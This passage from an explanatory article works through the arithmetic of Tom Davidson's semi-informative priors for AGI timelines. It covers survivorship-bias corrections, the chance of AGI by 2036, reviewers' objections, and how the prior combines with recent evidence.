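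Neither argument is strong enough to cancel the correction. The supplement's factor of three was chosen after both were discussed, so it already allows for them.

### Reference classes that include failures

Survivorship bias has much less effect on the other three reference classes. For mathematical conjectures, Davidson uses the AI Impacts rate of about 1/170 a year, which accounts for open conjectures. His data are best for this class, but he considers it the least informative because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

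Another class is developments that transformed work and society. Davidson's two examples are both successes, but he compares them with the whole of history, including the long periods that had none. He assumes that the chance of such a development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, and concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

The remaining class is a check on the method. If the method gave a high probability to every ambitious technology that scientists were pursuing in 2020, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies that year. If he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, and if he expects fewer than 0.25, it should be below 1/300. This class doesn't suffer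 from survivorship bias, because nobody yet knows which of the ten will succeed. But the bound depends on a guess about how many will, and anyone who bases that guess on famous successes will reintroduce the bias. Davidson puts very little trust in the exact numbers.

Even without the list of successes, a forecaster would have little reason to choose a first-trial probability above 1/100. Davidson favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is about 1/300.

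### The chance of AGI by 2036

Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose that date so that readers could compare his answer with Holden Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%.

With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI in the first n years is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). Counting from 1956, there were 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, and there will be 80 by the end of 2036 if AGI hasn't arrived. The chance that it arrives in the 16 years between is

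16 / (N + 79)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 years of failure and ten years remain, so the chance is

10 / (N + 79)

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Each figure in the last column is five eighths of the one beside it, almost entirely because 10 years remain instead of 16. With N at 300, the six extra years of failure lower the chance for the following year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

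Dividing the first-trial probability by three, from 1/100 to 1/300, only about halves the ten-year chance, from 5.6% to 2.6%. The formula adds 79 to N in both cases, so the denominator rises from 179 to 379, a factor of 2.1. The correction would have nearly its full effect on a very low first-trial probability, because 79 is small compared with an N of 1,000 or more. At the other extreme, Laplace's rule, with N equal to 2, gives a ten-year chance of only 12%, because 70 years of failure lower even a very optimistic prior.

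The invented list of ten goals gives a similar result. Including its unmet goals raised N from about 47 to about 113. In continuous time the chance is 10/(N + 80), so the correction lowers it from 7.9% to 5.2%. N rises by a factor of 2.4, but the forecast falls by a factor of only 1.5.

These results also help assess the sceptical argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried and failed for so long. Davidson argues that, as of 2020, this failure can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure has to come mainly from a belief that AGI would have looked extremely hard even in 1956.

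### How the other choices compare

Some of Davidson's other choices change the forecast as much as the correction for survivorship does. One is how much initial weight to give to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If that weight is 20%, and N is 300 otherwise, 64 years of failure raise it to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 299/363) = 23%

Multiplying the 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 by the remaining 77% gives 3.2%. With N at 100, the weight is 29% instead of 23%, and the correction lowers the chance from 8.9% to 6.3%.

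A forecaster should be careful about combining this adjustment with the factor of three. Some of the projects missing from the list failed because they were impossible, so the two adjustments partly correct for the same thing.

Giving some weight to impossibility can also make an initially optimistic prior produce a lower forecast than a cautious one. Laplace's rule starts with a first-trial probability of 1/2, so if AGI were possible, it would almost certainly have arrived by 2020. Its absence raises the same 20% weight on impossibility to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a higher chance.

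Researchers' effort may also be a better measure than calendar years. In this version of the model, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. He takes 4.3% a year, the growth of American research as a whole, as the normal rate for a field, and assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 normal years. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40 and the 64 before them as 159, so with N at 300 the chance is

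40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

This is twice the figure for calendar years. The extra years of past failure also count for more, so the chance doesn't rise by a factor of 2.5.

When Davidson measured progress by computation, his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%, compared with 8% for researchers and 4% for calendar years. Each trial was a 1% increase in the computation that developers had used to train a single AI system. He assumed that the price of computation would fall by a factor of 100 between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive training run by then would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Part of the increase in his estimate comes from giving half the weight to a later start date, which counts fewer past failures. The lower spending assumption was soon out of date, since OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

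The next table applies several of these choices, one at a time, to the ten years from the end of 2026. The third column repeats the second with the first-trial probability divided by three.

| Version of the model | First-trial probability of 1/100 | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years from 1956, one virtual success | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible | 3.9% | 2.0% |
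| Half a virtual success | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Start in 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Start in 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| Researchers' effort instead of calendar years | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The correction lowers the chance by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Its effect is largest with a start date of 2000, because fewer years of failure dilute it. Counting researchers' effort nearly cancels the correction, bringing the chance to 5.0%, close to the original 5.6%. A forecaster who corrects for survivorship but ignores the growth of the field could therefore end up further from a good estimate than one who makes neither adjustment.

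The 1650 row exaggerates the effect of an early start, because technology advanced much more slowly then. When Davidson started from 5000 BC but gave less weight to years with less economic growth or technical progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this lowered the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated from 2020, from 8.9% to 4–5%.

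Davidson's central estimate combines versions of the prior based on calendar years, researchers and computation. He initially gives each a weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, then reduces the weight of any version under which AGI should probably have arrived by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%.

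### Counting the same failure twice

A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the study, objected that these low priors double-count AGI's failure to arrive. A forecaster lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", then lowers the estimate again for each year of failure. But people may know that AGI is highly ambitious only because nobody has managed to build it.

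In his reply, Davidson said that the description would have been fair in 1956, since it was already clear that AGI would automate almost all labour. He had also struggled to find reference classes that supported a first-trial probability above 1/50. He conceded, though, that knowing about the failure might have made his preferred range too conservative.

His formula shows roughly how large the error could be. Each year of failure adds one to the denominator of the yearly chance, so a forecaster who has fully counted 70 years of failure twice has set N 70 too high. Correcting N from 300 to 230 raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 3.2%, and correcting it from 100 to 30 raises the chance from 5.6% to 9.2%. The objection is therefore more serious for optimists, whose N is small enough for 70 years to make a large difference.

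Correcting for survivorship doesn't involve this error, as long as the correction relies on the failure of other goals. It would if the forecaster put AGI on the list of unmet goals, estimated N from the list, and then updated on AGI's 70 years of failure. The forecaster should therefore leave AGI off the list, and should judge how hard AGI looked using evidence that people had in 1956. This might favour a higher first-trial probability, because the scientists at the Dartmouth workshop were very optimistic. Davidson agrees that their optimism is some evidence for a higher probability, but not enough to justify Laplace's 50%.

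### What the reviewers questioned

Academic reviewers of the study raised more general problems. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that readers of a less-than-ideal mathematical paper have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The factor of three is a good example, since it appears in the supplement and has a large effect on the conservative estimate.

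Another reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it might both give heads a 50% chance, but the first is much more confident in that figure. The reviewer preferred a set of priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and doubted that Davidson would bet large sums on his range.

Whether one uses the full range of priors or their average can affect decisions. In an example from Davidson's reply, investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Only one of five equally plausible priors implies that AGI is near. Averaging the five gives investing an expected value of 0.6, which is less than the 1 from not investing. A cautious decision-maker might instead minimize the largest possible regret, which is how far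 a choice could fall short of the better one. That is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so this person would invest, and would find the full range of priors more useful than the average.

Reviewers also questioned treating AGI research as a series of identical trials, since AGI may need several separate advances. Davidson tested a model that requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. With N at 300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred. The chance rose because the new model moves some of the chance of success from the early years to later ones.

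That result assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose each one has a first-trial probability of 50%, but the forecaster knows that some are still missing after 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Knowing what is still missing can matter far more than correcting a list of historical successes.

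### What the prior is worth in late 2026

Davidson warns that his framework isn't useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. Nobody should use base rates to predict the next iPhone's release date if Apple has already announced it. The evidence about AGI isn't that clear, but it is much stronger than it was in 2021, when Davidson gave scientific research as one example of a task at which AI systems were nowhere near human ability. By late 2026 AI systems were helping to settle Erdős's conjectures far faster than the old rate would predict.

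A forecaster combines such evidence with a prior by multiplying the prior odds of AGI by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive in the period divided by its probability if AGI won't. For example, if recent progress is 20 times as probable given AGI by the end of 2036 as it is otherwise, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by 20.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 before the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
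|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 63% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 54% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 16% |

The correction for survivorship lowers the chance by three percentage points before the evidence is considered and by 19 afterwards. The prior therefore still matters when the evidence is strong, and only overwhelming evidence would make it irrelevant. If the ratio were 1,000, both 1/100 and 1/300 would give a chance of more than 95%.

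The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and forecasters will disagree about the true value. Rapid progress would also be likely if AGI were 15 years away, which limits how strongly it can support arrival within the next ten. Good results in mathematics may be weak evidence about performance on tasks that lack a clear test of success. For a forecaster who is unsure whether the ratio is 5 or 50, that range adds far more uncertainty than the factor of three.

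Published forecasts rely mostly on this direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and the AI Futures Project models how quickly AI systems are improving. These forecasts use different definitions of AGI, so their dates aren't directly comparable with each other or with a base rate.

The median forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. The base rate gives a much lower chance. Counting calendar years from 1956, the probability of AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2047 is 5% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 11% with 1/100. Even the highest first-trial probability gives no more than 23%, because 70 years of failure limit the probability the formula can give for the next 21. Raising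 the 5% to the researchers' 50% would take other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18, and raising the 11% would take a ratio of 8. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts have generally moved towards earlier dates, which implies still higher ratios.

Base rates can't settle whether AGI already exists. Some researchers have argued since 2023 that large language models qualify because they can handle a very wide range of subjects and tasks. Davidson's definition is stricter about the range of tasks and the cost. Anyone who accepts a lower standard would need to close AGI's record on the date a system first met it, and to use a reference class of similarly modest goals. If that date were in 2026, the duration would be 70 years, slightly less than the median of 75 on Davidson's list.
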